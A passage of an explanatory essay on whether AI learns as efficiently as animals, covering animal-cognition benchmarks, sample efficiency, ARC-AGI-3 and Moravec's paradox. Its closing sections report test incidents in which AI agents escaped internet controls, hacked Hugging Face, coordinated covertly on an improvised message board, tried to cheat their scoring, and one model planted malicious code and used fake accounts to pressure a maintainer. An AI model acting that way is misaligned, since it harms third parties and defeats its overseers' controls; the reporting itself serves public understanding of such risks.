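The Animal-AI studies compared AI agents with children but did not test any animals. Voudouris and colleagues noted that comparisons with other species could only be indirect, because the animals had solved physical versions of the problems. They hoped later studies would let animals play the simulated versions with joysticks, touchscreens or virtual reality.

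A contest at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, came closer. *Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a test of whether AI agents could cope with changes in what they see. Mice and AI agents performed the same task, finding their way to a visible target in a simulated natural scene. The agents saw low-resolution grayscale images, chosen to approximate a mouse's eyesight.

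One part of the contest measured robustness. Teams could train their agents in the ordinary scene and in fog, and the organizers then tested the agents on visual changes the teams hadn't seen. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning agent, which used a small network with only two layers of image filters. It reached the target 96.8% of the time in the ordinary scene and 94% in the altered ones, for an average score of 95.4%. A 24-layer network that the team also tried reached the target 81% and 51% of the time, because it had adapted too closely to its training images.

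The mice did the foraging task while researchers recorded the activity of more than 19,000 neurons in the visual areas of their brains. According to Pham and colleagues, mice keep navigating steadily when the scenery changes and adapt after very little exposure. But the 95.4% ranks the network against other teams' networks, not mice, so it doesn't mean the agent matched or beat a mouse.

The team's biggest improvement in the altered scenes, from 88% to 94%, came from adding a step that adjusts each image for overall brightness. Changes in lighting were a major part of the test. The step was good engineering, but it prepared the agent for a particular kind of change, whereas mice are interesting because they can handle so many kinds.

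A separate part of the contest scored how well a network's internal activity predicted the activity of the mouse neurons. The same team won this part with a very different network, which had 16 layers of image filters and about 12 times as many adjustable values as the robust agent. The network that navigated best was therefore not the one that best matched the mouse's brain. An AI system can match an animal's behavior on a task without working the way the animal does, so it is risky to assume that the system also has the animal's other abilities.

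### Clever Hans and the search for shortcuts

Animal psychologists learned to distrust correct answers after the case of Clever Hans, the horse Tyre mentioned. In Germany in 1904, Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, tell the time and identify the composers of pieces of music, answering by tapping a hoof. Skeptics suspected his trainer was signaling to him, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away. An official investigation that year concluded that his abilities were genuine.

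The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tells the story of Hans in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk she gave at NeurIPS 2025. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst used better controls and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been watching for tiny changes of expression that signaled when to stop tapping. Pfungst couldn't hide those changes even when he tried. Removing the trainer had been a sensible control, but it tested only one explanation, and nobody had thought of the correct one.

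Mitchell advises researchers to study AI systems the way psychologists now study animals and babies. They should think of other ways the subject could have succeeded, then design experiments to rule them out. They should also vary the problem in ways that wouldn't matter to someone who understood it, and study the mistakes as well as the score.

In the Animal-AI results, Voudouris and colleagues looked at two tests involving a Y-shaped fence. The competition's winning agent did well when it was outside the Y and the food was inside, but very badly when the positions were swapped. Changing the color of the walls, floor and ceiling also affected how well the agents did when they only had to go to food they could see. Neither change should matter much to an agent that understood barriers, so these agents had probably learned shortcuts that worked in their training arenas.

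Translating a test into a form that a machine can take may create new shortcuts. Mitchell's group gave AI models visual puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside" and "outside". The models did much better when the researchers replaced the colors with numbers in a text grid. But the models gave the intended rule for only about 70% of their correct answers, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' rules relied on the size of the numbers, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. People looking at the colored version didn't have that clue.

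Failures can mislead as well. Babies under about nine months didn't look for hidden objects, so the psychologist Jean Piaget thought they didn't know the objects still existed. Many later researchers concluded that the babies did know, but forgot to search or couldn't coordinate the movements. Similarly, when Mitchell's group gave AI models the puzzles as pictures, the models sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it, for instance because they misjudged the size of the grid. The language models that kept rolling past the food may have had the same kind of problem.

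The scores for living subjects can be disputed too. In a 2007 study, babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. Other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced when it reached the top and showed that the babies might simply have liked the bouncing. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more babies and found no significant preference. AI researchers can borrow well-designed tasks from decades of animal research, but the results of that research may not be reliable enough to serve as a passing score.

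### Why there is no single "cat level"

These tests are useful for measuring AI because they require little or no language, so a model can't do well just by writing fluently. Each task tests a particular ability, and researchers can reset an AI agent and run it thousands of times, which they can't do with an animal. The original competition used hidden tests, which made good results hard to fake, but the organizers later published the tests, so developers can now train on them.

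The tests don't place an agent at a single overall level of ability. The two best competition agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, earned almost identical totals on the 40 tests that the children played, and both did better than about 22% of the children. But their scores on particular kinds of test were very different. Ironbar was at the 97th percentile of the children for finding food but at the first percentile when the colors changed. Trrrrr was at the 75th percentile for avoiding danger and at the very bottom for object permanence. Because agents with such different abilities can earn the same total, a "cat-level" total would be little evidence of which of a cat's abilities an agent had.

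Animals don't line up on a single scale, either. In the competition, three agents passed every test in the T-maze, which researchers have also used with nematodes, but no agent came close to mastering the problems based on work with young chicks. How AI compares with animals therefore depends on which tasks the tester picks, and these results don't place it somewhere between a worm and a chicken. The closest task to LeCun's house cat is the escape task, modeled on old experiments in which cats and other animals had to get out of a box. The best agents passed half of those tests, but that score doesn't mean they are half as smart as a cat.

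Bodies also complicate the comparison, because a ball that can only roll and turn can't show whether it has a cat's agility or a squirrel's ability to handle a nut. *Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) is a successor environment whose agent has four legs and eight joints, and it adds a test on rough ground. This body is more like a real animal's, but an agent might now fail because it can't walk to the food, even if it knows exactly where the food is. Senses raise similar problems. Guimaraes (2025) took a maze that mice had learned in complete darkness, rebuilt it on a screen for people and AI agents, and narrowed their field of view to imitate a mouse feeling its way.

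The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues have proposed a much more demanding comparison, the "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. In the embodied version, an artificial animal has to interact with the world as well as its living counterpart does. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. This test would be hard to pass with one shortcut, because a beaver has to cope with whatever water, mud and wood it finds.

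It would also specify the species, which people who talk about "animal-level" AI rarely do. But each species would need its own test, and someone would still have to decide which of them, if any, should count as a warning.

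## Do animals really learn from less data than AI?

When people say that AI can't learn like a squirrel or a cat, they often mean that it needs far more practice. Researchers use the term sample efficiency for how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level on a new task. The best-known comparisons make AI look very inefficient. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving systems on billions of miles of data. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a frontier language model trains on tens of trillions of words and word fragments. An AI called AlphaStar studied about 18 years of human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years to reach the top league in the strategy game StarCraft II.

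A teenager learning to drive has already spent 16 years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. A learner's prior knowledge is whatever it brings to a task from evolution, earlier life or earlier training. Whether animals learn from less data than AI depends largely on whether you count that prior knowledge.

### Honeybees in a picture maze

Eleni Shor, an intern at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, looked for a task that both bees and AI systems had been tested on, and chose recognizing pictures. The bee results came from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues ran in Australia in 2004.

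Their maze had three chambers in a row. In the first, a bee saw a sample picture and flew through a hole in its center. From the second, it could see four more pictures through a clear sheet. These were on the far wall of the third chamber, and each had a tube in its center. The tube in the matching picture led to sugar water. The four pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, some plant stems and a landscape. Every ten minutes the researchers changed the sample and shuffled the positions, so a bee couldn't succeed by going back to the same spot.

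Each bee had made about 80 rewarded visits when testing began on the third day of training. The bees then chose the matching picture 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They did just as well with two sets of pictures they had never seen. In the hardest version, none of the four pictures was identical to the sample, so a bee that had seen one landscape had to fly to a different landscape. Shor puts their success rate there at about 60% too, which is impressive because the training had only required them to find an exact match. When all four pictures were the same, the bees chose at random, so they weren't finding the sugar by smell.

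Few-shot learning means learning a new category or task from a handful of examples. Shor calls the bees' task one-shot because a bee sees a single sample of the category it has to find. But the bees needed about 80 visits to learn the task, after two days of learning to get through the maze. Shor guesses that the repetition taught them what the task was rather than what a landscape looks like. That seems right, since they coped with new pictures immediately. They may still have learned a little during the tests, because correct choices still earned sugar and each bee made about 28 visits in the hardest version. The researchers tried to prevent this by limiting each test to about two visits per bee, with at least 40 minutes of ordinary training between tests.

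Shor compares the bees with an AI system that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. That system also saw one example of each new category, but its developers had already trained it to notice features that help with such tasks, and this training should be counted too. Shor estimates that AI systems need orders of magnitude more of this practice than the bees had.

| | Honeybees | Image classifier |
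|---|---|---|
| Examples of each new category | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier practice | About 80 rewarded visits each | Orders of magnitude more practice tasks |
| Correct choices | About 60% of four-way choices | 72.8% of five-way choices |
| Estimated calculations per choice | 20 billion | 20 million |

Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five options. Other classifiers scored up to about 90%, but Shor chose the weakest so that the bees and the classifier would be roughly equal in skill. The bees probably had harder pictures, because two of their four categories were similar flowers. They also had a worse view, since each picture would have looked about as sharp as an image 20 pixels wide from where they chose. This may be why they got only 60% even on exact matches.

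### How bees ended up in an AI forecast

Shor was mainly interested in the last row of the table. A bee's brain has about a million neurons and a billion connections. Borrowing estimates for human neurons, Shor calculated that simulating the parts responsible for vision and learning would take about 4 billion basic calculations a second. If a bee takes five seconds to choose a picture, then:

4 billion × 5 = 20 billion calculations per choice

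20 billion / 20 million = 1,000

So the classifier matched the bees with about a thousandth of the computation. The five seconds was a guess, and the estimates of what brains compute could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

The comparison was meant to check a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In a 2020 draft report, she tried to predict when someone would build "transformative" AI, which she defined as AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Her method, called biological anchors, used living things to estimate how much computation such an AI would need. One assumption was that running the AI would take about as much computation as a human brain performs. Cotra divided her probability among several anchors and gave a 10% chance that all of them were much too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. Her best guess gave a median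 date of 2050, and *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her conservative and aggressive versions as 2090 and 2040.

If AI needs only a thousandth of a bee's computation to do what a bee does, perhaps it also needs only a thousandth of a person's to do what a person does. When Shor put that ratio into Cotra's model and changed nothing else, the median forecast moved from 2050 to 2035. Shor thought the result was too uncertain to adopt in full and advised moving the median only to about 2045.

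Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison was unfair to the bees. A bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge distance, while the classifier only classifies images. Bees could probably recognize a wider range of images, such as stylized drawings. A bee might also know the right answer 90% of the time but fly to it only 60% of the time because it sometimes wants to do something else. Shah made what he called a wild guess that a transformative AI would need about 20 times less computation than a human brain, rather than 1,000 times less. That also gave a date of about 2045.

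*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible, although most of the assumptions that critics attacked at the time have held up. Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. Shah's objection still applies to any comparison on a single task, because a program built for one job has an advantage over an animal that evolved to do hundreds.

The bee study also weakens the case for being reassured by AI's slow learning. Shor concluded that bees probably do learn from fewer examples than AI, but still moved the forecast to an earlier date.

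### Mice that learn in ten drinks

The most striking evidence for fast animal learning comes from a maze that suits mice. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a mouse's cage to a dark labyrinth and left the mouse alone for the night. The entrance corridor split in two, and each branch kept splitting through six levels, ending in 64 dead ends. One dead end had a spout that gave a drop of water and then shut off for 90 seconds.

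Ten thirsty mice had no reason to expect water in the maze, but each found it in less than 2,000 seconds. Their first trips from the entrance to the water spout could take hundreds of steps, where a step is a move from one junction to the next. After about ten drinks, their rate of wrong turns had fallen by almost two-thirds, and late in the night about three-quarters of the trips were perfect. The way out was even easier. On their first trip back, most mice got from a dead end to the entrance without a wrong turn.

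To check whether the mice were following their own scent, the researchers rotated the maze 180 degrees. Three of four mice still went to the water on their next entry, before trying the place where a scent trail would have led them. The fourth tried that place once and then found the water.

A perfect run through the labyrinth takes six correct choices in a row, each among three options. There are 729 possible sequences, so identifying the right one requires about 10 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In standard laboratory tasks, a mouse typically needs thousands of trials over many weeks to learn a single two-way choice, such as which way to move in response to a picture. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that mice learned about 1,000 times faster in the labyrinth.

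Both numbers describe the same species, so a mouse has no single sample efficiency. A maze of tunnels is much like a burrow, but mice in the wild do nothing like responding to pictures on cue. Mice also seem to enter the maze already knowing how to search it. They preferred going forward to turning back, and tended to alternate left and right turns. A simulated mouse that followed four such habits and otherwise moved at random explored about 87% as efficiently as the real ones. The habits barely differed between animals, thirsty or not, which suggests that the mice didn't learn them that night.

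Counting only the ten drinks also understates how much experience the mouse had. A mouse makes about 2,000 decisions an hour in the labyrinth, most of them without a reward. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) tested mice in a three-dimensional maze and used computer models to work out when the mice learned. Much of the learning seems to happen before the first reward, while the animal builds up a picture of its surroundings. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, the brain regions usually credited with rapid learning, could still learn, but took longer because they explored less efficiently.

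*Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* shows inherited knowledge and learning working together. Mice quickly learned the layout of a new arena, but they didn't have to learn which escape routes to prefer. When a threat appeared, they tended to take the shortest route to shelter, even though they had never practiced an escape there.

### Does evolution count as training?

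People who think animals are far better learners can point to how fast they learn. Those who disagree say this compares an animal prepared by hundreds of millions of years of evolution with a network that starts from random numbers. They think a fair comparison should either include the animal's evolution and earlier life along with the AI's pretraining, or leave all of that out and count only learning during the new task.

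Some of what looks like quick learning in people is recognition of things they already know. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested how much people rely on prior knowledge by disguising the things players normally recognize in a simple video game, such as ladders and monsters. Hiding the main clues to objects raised the time people needed to finish from under two minutes to more than 20. Similar changes made little difference to an AI agent in a smaller version of the game, because it hadn't been using those clues.

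It is harder to say how much training evolution represents. If each animal that lived and died counts as a trial, evolution has run far more trials than any AI company. But it could pass on very little of what those animals experienced. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, and only part of it concerns the brain. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that evolution can record only features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. He thinks we therefore inherit only a few ancient assumptions, which we share with many other species. Two examples are that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals.

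So evolution is a poor match for pretraining. Pretraining gives a language model facts about programming tools and French history, while evolution gives an animal a way of learning, some drives and a few sound assumptions. This inheritance may be more valuable than a library's worth of text, but it wasn't learned from text. Counting it as equivalent to trillions of words obscures the question of how so little inherited information makes such a good learner.

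An animal's earlier life is a better comparison, because it is actual experience. A child hears relatively few words but also takes in sights, other sounds and touch all day, and by some estimates this adds up to at least as much data as a frontier model's training text. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this explains much. People born both deaf and blind receive only a small fraction of the usual data, yet they are basically as capable as anyone else, except where the missing senses matter directly.

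Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving with a self-driving car's whole training. He instead proposes giving the AI the equivalent of 18 years to explore virtual worlds, watch videos and read books, followed by 30 hours in a car. He says no existing general-purpose learning method would produce a human-level driver this way, because if one could, a company would have used it instead of spending years on a harder approach. This is the best argument that a real gap remains after allowing for prior knowledge. It is weaker as a measurement of that gap, because nobody has run the experiment and a system that could do it might be too large for a car's computer.

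Patel, who interviewed Sutton, makes a different argument for the gap. He uses the measured relationship between a model's size, its training data and its errors to argue that even making a model infinitely large would reduce the text it needs to predict new text equally well by only about a factor of ten. One objection is that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next word, so next-word prediction is an odd way to compare them.

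AI does much better if we count only the data from the new task. A frontier model can often pick up an invented notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing agent from 2024, learned quickly even without pretraining. After about two hours of play in each of a set of Atari games, it beat the human benchmark on average, though it still struggled in games where rewards were rare. It learned a model of each game, which it used to plan ahead, and it reused old experience to learn more from it.

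People also disagree about whether to count that extra mental practice. AlphaZero, a board-game program, trained on 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. Someone training a self-driving car with real cars would care more about the number of real trials, because crashes cost money.

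### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet's answer to these arguments is to put prior knowledge and experience into the definition of intelligence. He defines it as skill-acquisition efficiency: how well a system turns what it already knows, and the practice it gets, into skill at new tasks, allowing for how different those tasks are from what it has met before. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives a simplified version, which amounts to:

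intelligence = speed of learning new skills / (experience + prior knowledge + built-in structure)

The plus signs are only schematic, because evolution, reading and practice have no common unit, but the formula still shows why high scores can mislead. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores the right move for every situation in a video game. With enough examples, it could play any one game superbly, but it would be no better prepared for a different one. Developers can increase a system's skill with unlimited data or unlimited hand-coded knowledge, but neither makes the system more intelligent in his sense.

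He claims only that this definition is useful for designing tests, not that it is the one true definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue, one speaker doubts that intelligence is nothing more than efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That is enough for a benchmark, but the definition has a drawback as a danger marker because it doesn't count skill that a system already has.

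Chollet also wants tests to assume only the knowledge that people are born with, and says they shouldn't be used on AI systems that start with more. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude every language model. In practice, he and his colleagues at the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation design puzzles in which extra knowledge shouldn't help.

### ARC-AGI-3: learning a game without the rules

The foundation's latest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts people and AI models into small games they have never seen, without telling them the rules or the goal. A player sees a grid of colored squares and has a few possible actions. The games use objects, simple physics and geometry, but no words, numbers or familiar symbols. To win, a player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it.

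The score depends on how many actions the player takes, including the ones spent exploring. For each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If a person finishes in 10 actions and an AI takes 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. The human figure comes from ten members of the public per game, all playing it for the first time. It includes only people who finished the level, so it reflects fairly competent players. Later levels count for more because they require understanding the earlier ones.

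In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and that spring ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that scores then rose very quickly, with GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in early July, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% later that month and GPT-6 at 99.95% at the start of September. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%, but DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored only 5.81% in October.

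According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one version of GPT-6 used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to need more exploration than people even once it could finish the games. The model developed a compact shorthand for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan its moves. Sutton might not call this learning, since the model itself doesn't change, but by the measure the test's designers chose, the best models now learn these games from less experience than people do.

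Several things limit that result:

- **Thinking is free.** The test counts actions in the game, not the reasoning between them. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the human testers earned about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.
- **Memory matters a great deal.** The same model got 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next.
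- **Human help can pass for learning.** With a set of tools and strategies from Duke researchers, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation keeps its main test games secret and uses no such specially designed help for official scores.

Developers might also have trained their models on many similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with its older puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used their color code without being told about it. The foundation deliberately made the secret games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out. The games are also small, predictable worlds with definite endings. A mouse couldn't play them, and winning them all wouldn't show that a model could find water in a real maze.

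### What a sample-efficiency threshold would have to fix

Suppose a government wanted stricter rules for AI companies to take effect when an AI learns a new task as quickly as a cat. It would first have to choose many tasks, because the same mouse could appear to learn 1,000 times faster or slower depending on the task. The set should include both tasks that suit the animal and tasks that don't. All of them should be new to the AI, and the testers would have to keep them secret.

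Testers would then have to choose what to count. Rewards, visits, actions and hours can give very different answers, as the bees and mice show. Actions are probably the best choice, provided they include unrewarded exploration, because each one exposes the learner to some risk and they mean roughly the same thing for an animal and a machine. Testers should report imagined practice and computing costs separately, since one system could need $340 of computing to learn a small game and another only a few cents. They should also fix the required level of success, how much the AI may remember between steps and which tools it may use.

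Prior knowledge is the one thing researchers can't equalize between animals and AI, because nobody can remove what a cat inherited through evolution or give it an AI's pretraining. The government could still choose a test that fits its question. If it wants to know how soon an AI could master an unfamiliar job, it should test the model as released, with its prior knowledge intact. Testing whether the AI's learning method is as good as an animal's would require training a new system from scratch on a controlled amount of experience, which is slower, more expensive and less relevant to what existing models can do.

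Such a threshold might not give much notice. OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.78% to 99.95% in eight weeks, so a government that waited for human-level scores on that test would have had only that long to prepare after the first modest success.

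## Can AI be dangerous without learning like an animal?

In 2026, AI systems proved the most famous open conjecture in mathematics and broke into a real company's computers, while robots still struggled with household chores. These events suggest that AI can be dangerous without learning like a cat or a squirrel, contrary to what people who wait for that kind of learning assume.

### Moravec's paradox

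Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* illustrates the idea with a chess robot, for which working out moves that beat a grandmaster is easier than physically moving the pieces.

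Moravec also had a theory of why human reasoning works, which gives some support to people who want to wait. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", according to You On AI Field Guide's *Moravec's Paradox*. He believed it was effective only because it rests on much older, mostly unconscious knowledge of sensing and moving. Sutton made nearly the same point when he called language a small veneer. If this is true of machines too, an AI that reasons without an animal's knowledge of sensing and moving should fail as soon as it has to deal with the real world.

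But Moravec was describing people, and his paradox makes it risky to extend the theory to machines. The paradox is that computers can acquire some of an adult's abstract skills without an infant's physical ones.

Moravec's paradox is also a poor guide to what AI will do next. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, says that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly related to how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't outline each cat in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* argues that human and machine difficulty are poorly matched rather than opposite. People don't usually call it a paradox that recognizing a printed digit is now easy for both, or that predicting next year's stock prices is hard for both.

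The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further and calls the paradox neither true nor useful, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He thinks it reflects AI technologists' values more than the facts. Narayanan is not an alarmist, since he also calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth, but his criticism still weakens the case for waiting. If a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines, we can't infer that an AI that fails at what a cat can do will also fail at tasks people find harder.

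AI can develop abilities in a different order from animals. Evolution could give language only to animals that could already feed themselves and raise young, because every generation had to survive. A language model doesn't need those skills first, because people supply its electricity and a huge written record of what creatures with bodies have learned.

### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early days, built an argument on this difference. After watching Patel's interview with Sutton, he replied in October 2025 with the essay "Animals vs Ghosts". Later that month he explained his argument to Patel in the interview *Andrej Karpathy*.

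Karpathy points out that a zebra can run after its mother within minutes of being born. It hasn't had time to learn this by trial and error, so evolution must have built in most of the ability. AI companies can't rerun evolution, so they train networks to imitate what people have put on the internet. The result is what Karpathy calls a ghost, a fully digital thing that mimics humans and starts from a different place in the range of possible minds. He describes pretraining as "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

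Patel objected that pretraining supplies knowledge rather than a way of finding it. Karpathy partly agreed, but said that the network also develops general procedures for solving problems, including the ability to learn from the text it is given. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it and do badly on tasks unlike anything online. He would like to remove much of it and keep the problem-solving procedures, which he calls a "cognitive core".

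In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that intelligence and knowledge can be neatly separated. He says that a version of himself who was equally smart but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb".

In a passage quoted in lnebres's *speaking with ghosts*, Karpathy writes that further training might make ghosts more like animals, or that they might drift further away and still change the world. He suggests that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. LeCun used airliners to argue that safety work was premature, but Karpathy's comparison supports the opposite view, because planes could carry out air raids without being able to land on a branch like a bird.

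Karpathy's argument establishes only that AI may become very capable without passing through a cat-like stage. He wasn't arguing that language models are dangerous, and none of this shows that they are. He told Patel that it would take about a decade to build agents that could work like an employee, partly because you can't just tell today's agents something and expect them to remember it.

### How a slow learner can compensate

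A model that learns slowly can practice for longer than any animal lives. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After that much training, fewer situations are entirely new to the model, though Sutton and Javed are right that the world always produces new ones.

Developers can also copy what one system has learned. A mouse that has mastered a labyrinth can't hand the route to another mouse, so 10,000 mice need 10,000 lots of practice. For software, the cost is shared:

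practice per working copy = total practice / number of copies

Suppose a model needs 10,000 times as much practice as an animal to learn a skill (the number is invented). If its developer then runs 10,000 copies of the trained model, the practice per copy is the same as the animal's. Sharing practice this way helps with skills that many copies will use, such as finding flaws in software, but not when one copy faces a problem that nobody expected.

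For that problem, a model relies on its context, meaning the text it has in front of it, which can include its own notes. Karpathy compares what a model retains from training to a hazy memory of something you read a year ago, and the context to working memory. Patel had calculated how different they are. Take the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion adjustable values, and assume that each takes up 16 bits:

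stored from training: 70 billion × 16 / 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token

stored from context: 320 kilobytes ≈ 2.6 million bits per token

The model has about 35 million times as much storage for each token in its context as for each token in its training data. Storage isn't the same as learning, and Mowshowitz points out that most training tokens contain little new information. But the difference helps explain why a model answers questions about a book much better when the chapter is in its context.

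Mowshowitz thinks people make too much of continual learning. In principle, a developer could put everything a model needs to remember into its context, so he considers sample efficiency the more important gap.

Karpathy's experience suggests that context isn't a full substitute for learning. When he wrote a small chatbot program in an unusual way, the models helping him kept trying to restore the standard version. Mowshowitz had also seen models repeat a mistake because it fit the patterns they had learned, even after someone had corrected them. Those were 2025 models, and later ones may do better. Still, these examples show that learned habits can override information in the context, and a determined opponent would look for that weakness.

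### A proof without a precedent

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is correct and is written in a language that lets a computer check every step.

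Nobody had ever written a proof for Claude to imitate. A system that began by copying human text can therefore produce something no human had managed in more than 150 years.

The best reply is that producing the proof was still a familiar kind of task, in a field that LeCun already treats as an exception because a computer can check the work. That is fair, so we can't infer from the proof how an AI would cope with people who fight back. But software is his other exception, and a skilled system can do real damage there.

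### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced the agents' safeguards to find out what they could do. The agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They obtained limited private data and login credentials, and copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI says its products and customer data weren't affected.

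Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own.

The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were impossible, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research. Cotra also made the biological-anchors forecast. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to be working alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

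The agents' discoveries went into shared notes rather than the model's connections, because this was a test and not a training run. OpenAI says that such boards often began when one agent left a note as external memory and others noticed it. The agent that started the main board passed its findings to a newer agent with the same task, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. This is a clear example of shared notes and large numbers of agents making up for a lack of lasting memory.

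*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same investigation, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. But they had read about a stricter scoring system and believed it would disqualify them for getting the answer the wrong way. OpenAI's version didn't check how they got the answer. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist, because shared notes spread the error as easily as they spread discoveries. The agents also interfered with one another's work.

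Some of these numbers are rough, because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and gave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report. The basic facts don't depend on the exact counts, since OpenAI's own account matches the report on what the investigated agents did.

### The UK test and other incidents

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem. AISI's *Incident Report* says its testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off some safety filters. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports 19 cases of agents taking unauthorized action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports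 that the company's Claude Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

One explanation is that the model thought the situation was a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

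Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious. Meta disclosed that, after a similar testing error, one of its models had exploited a weakness at another company.

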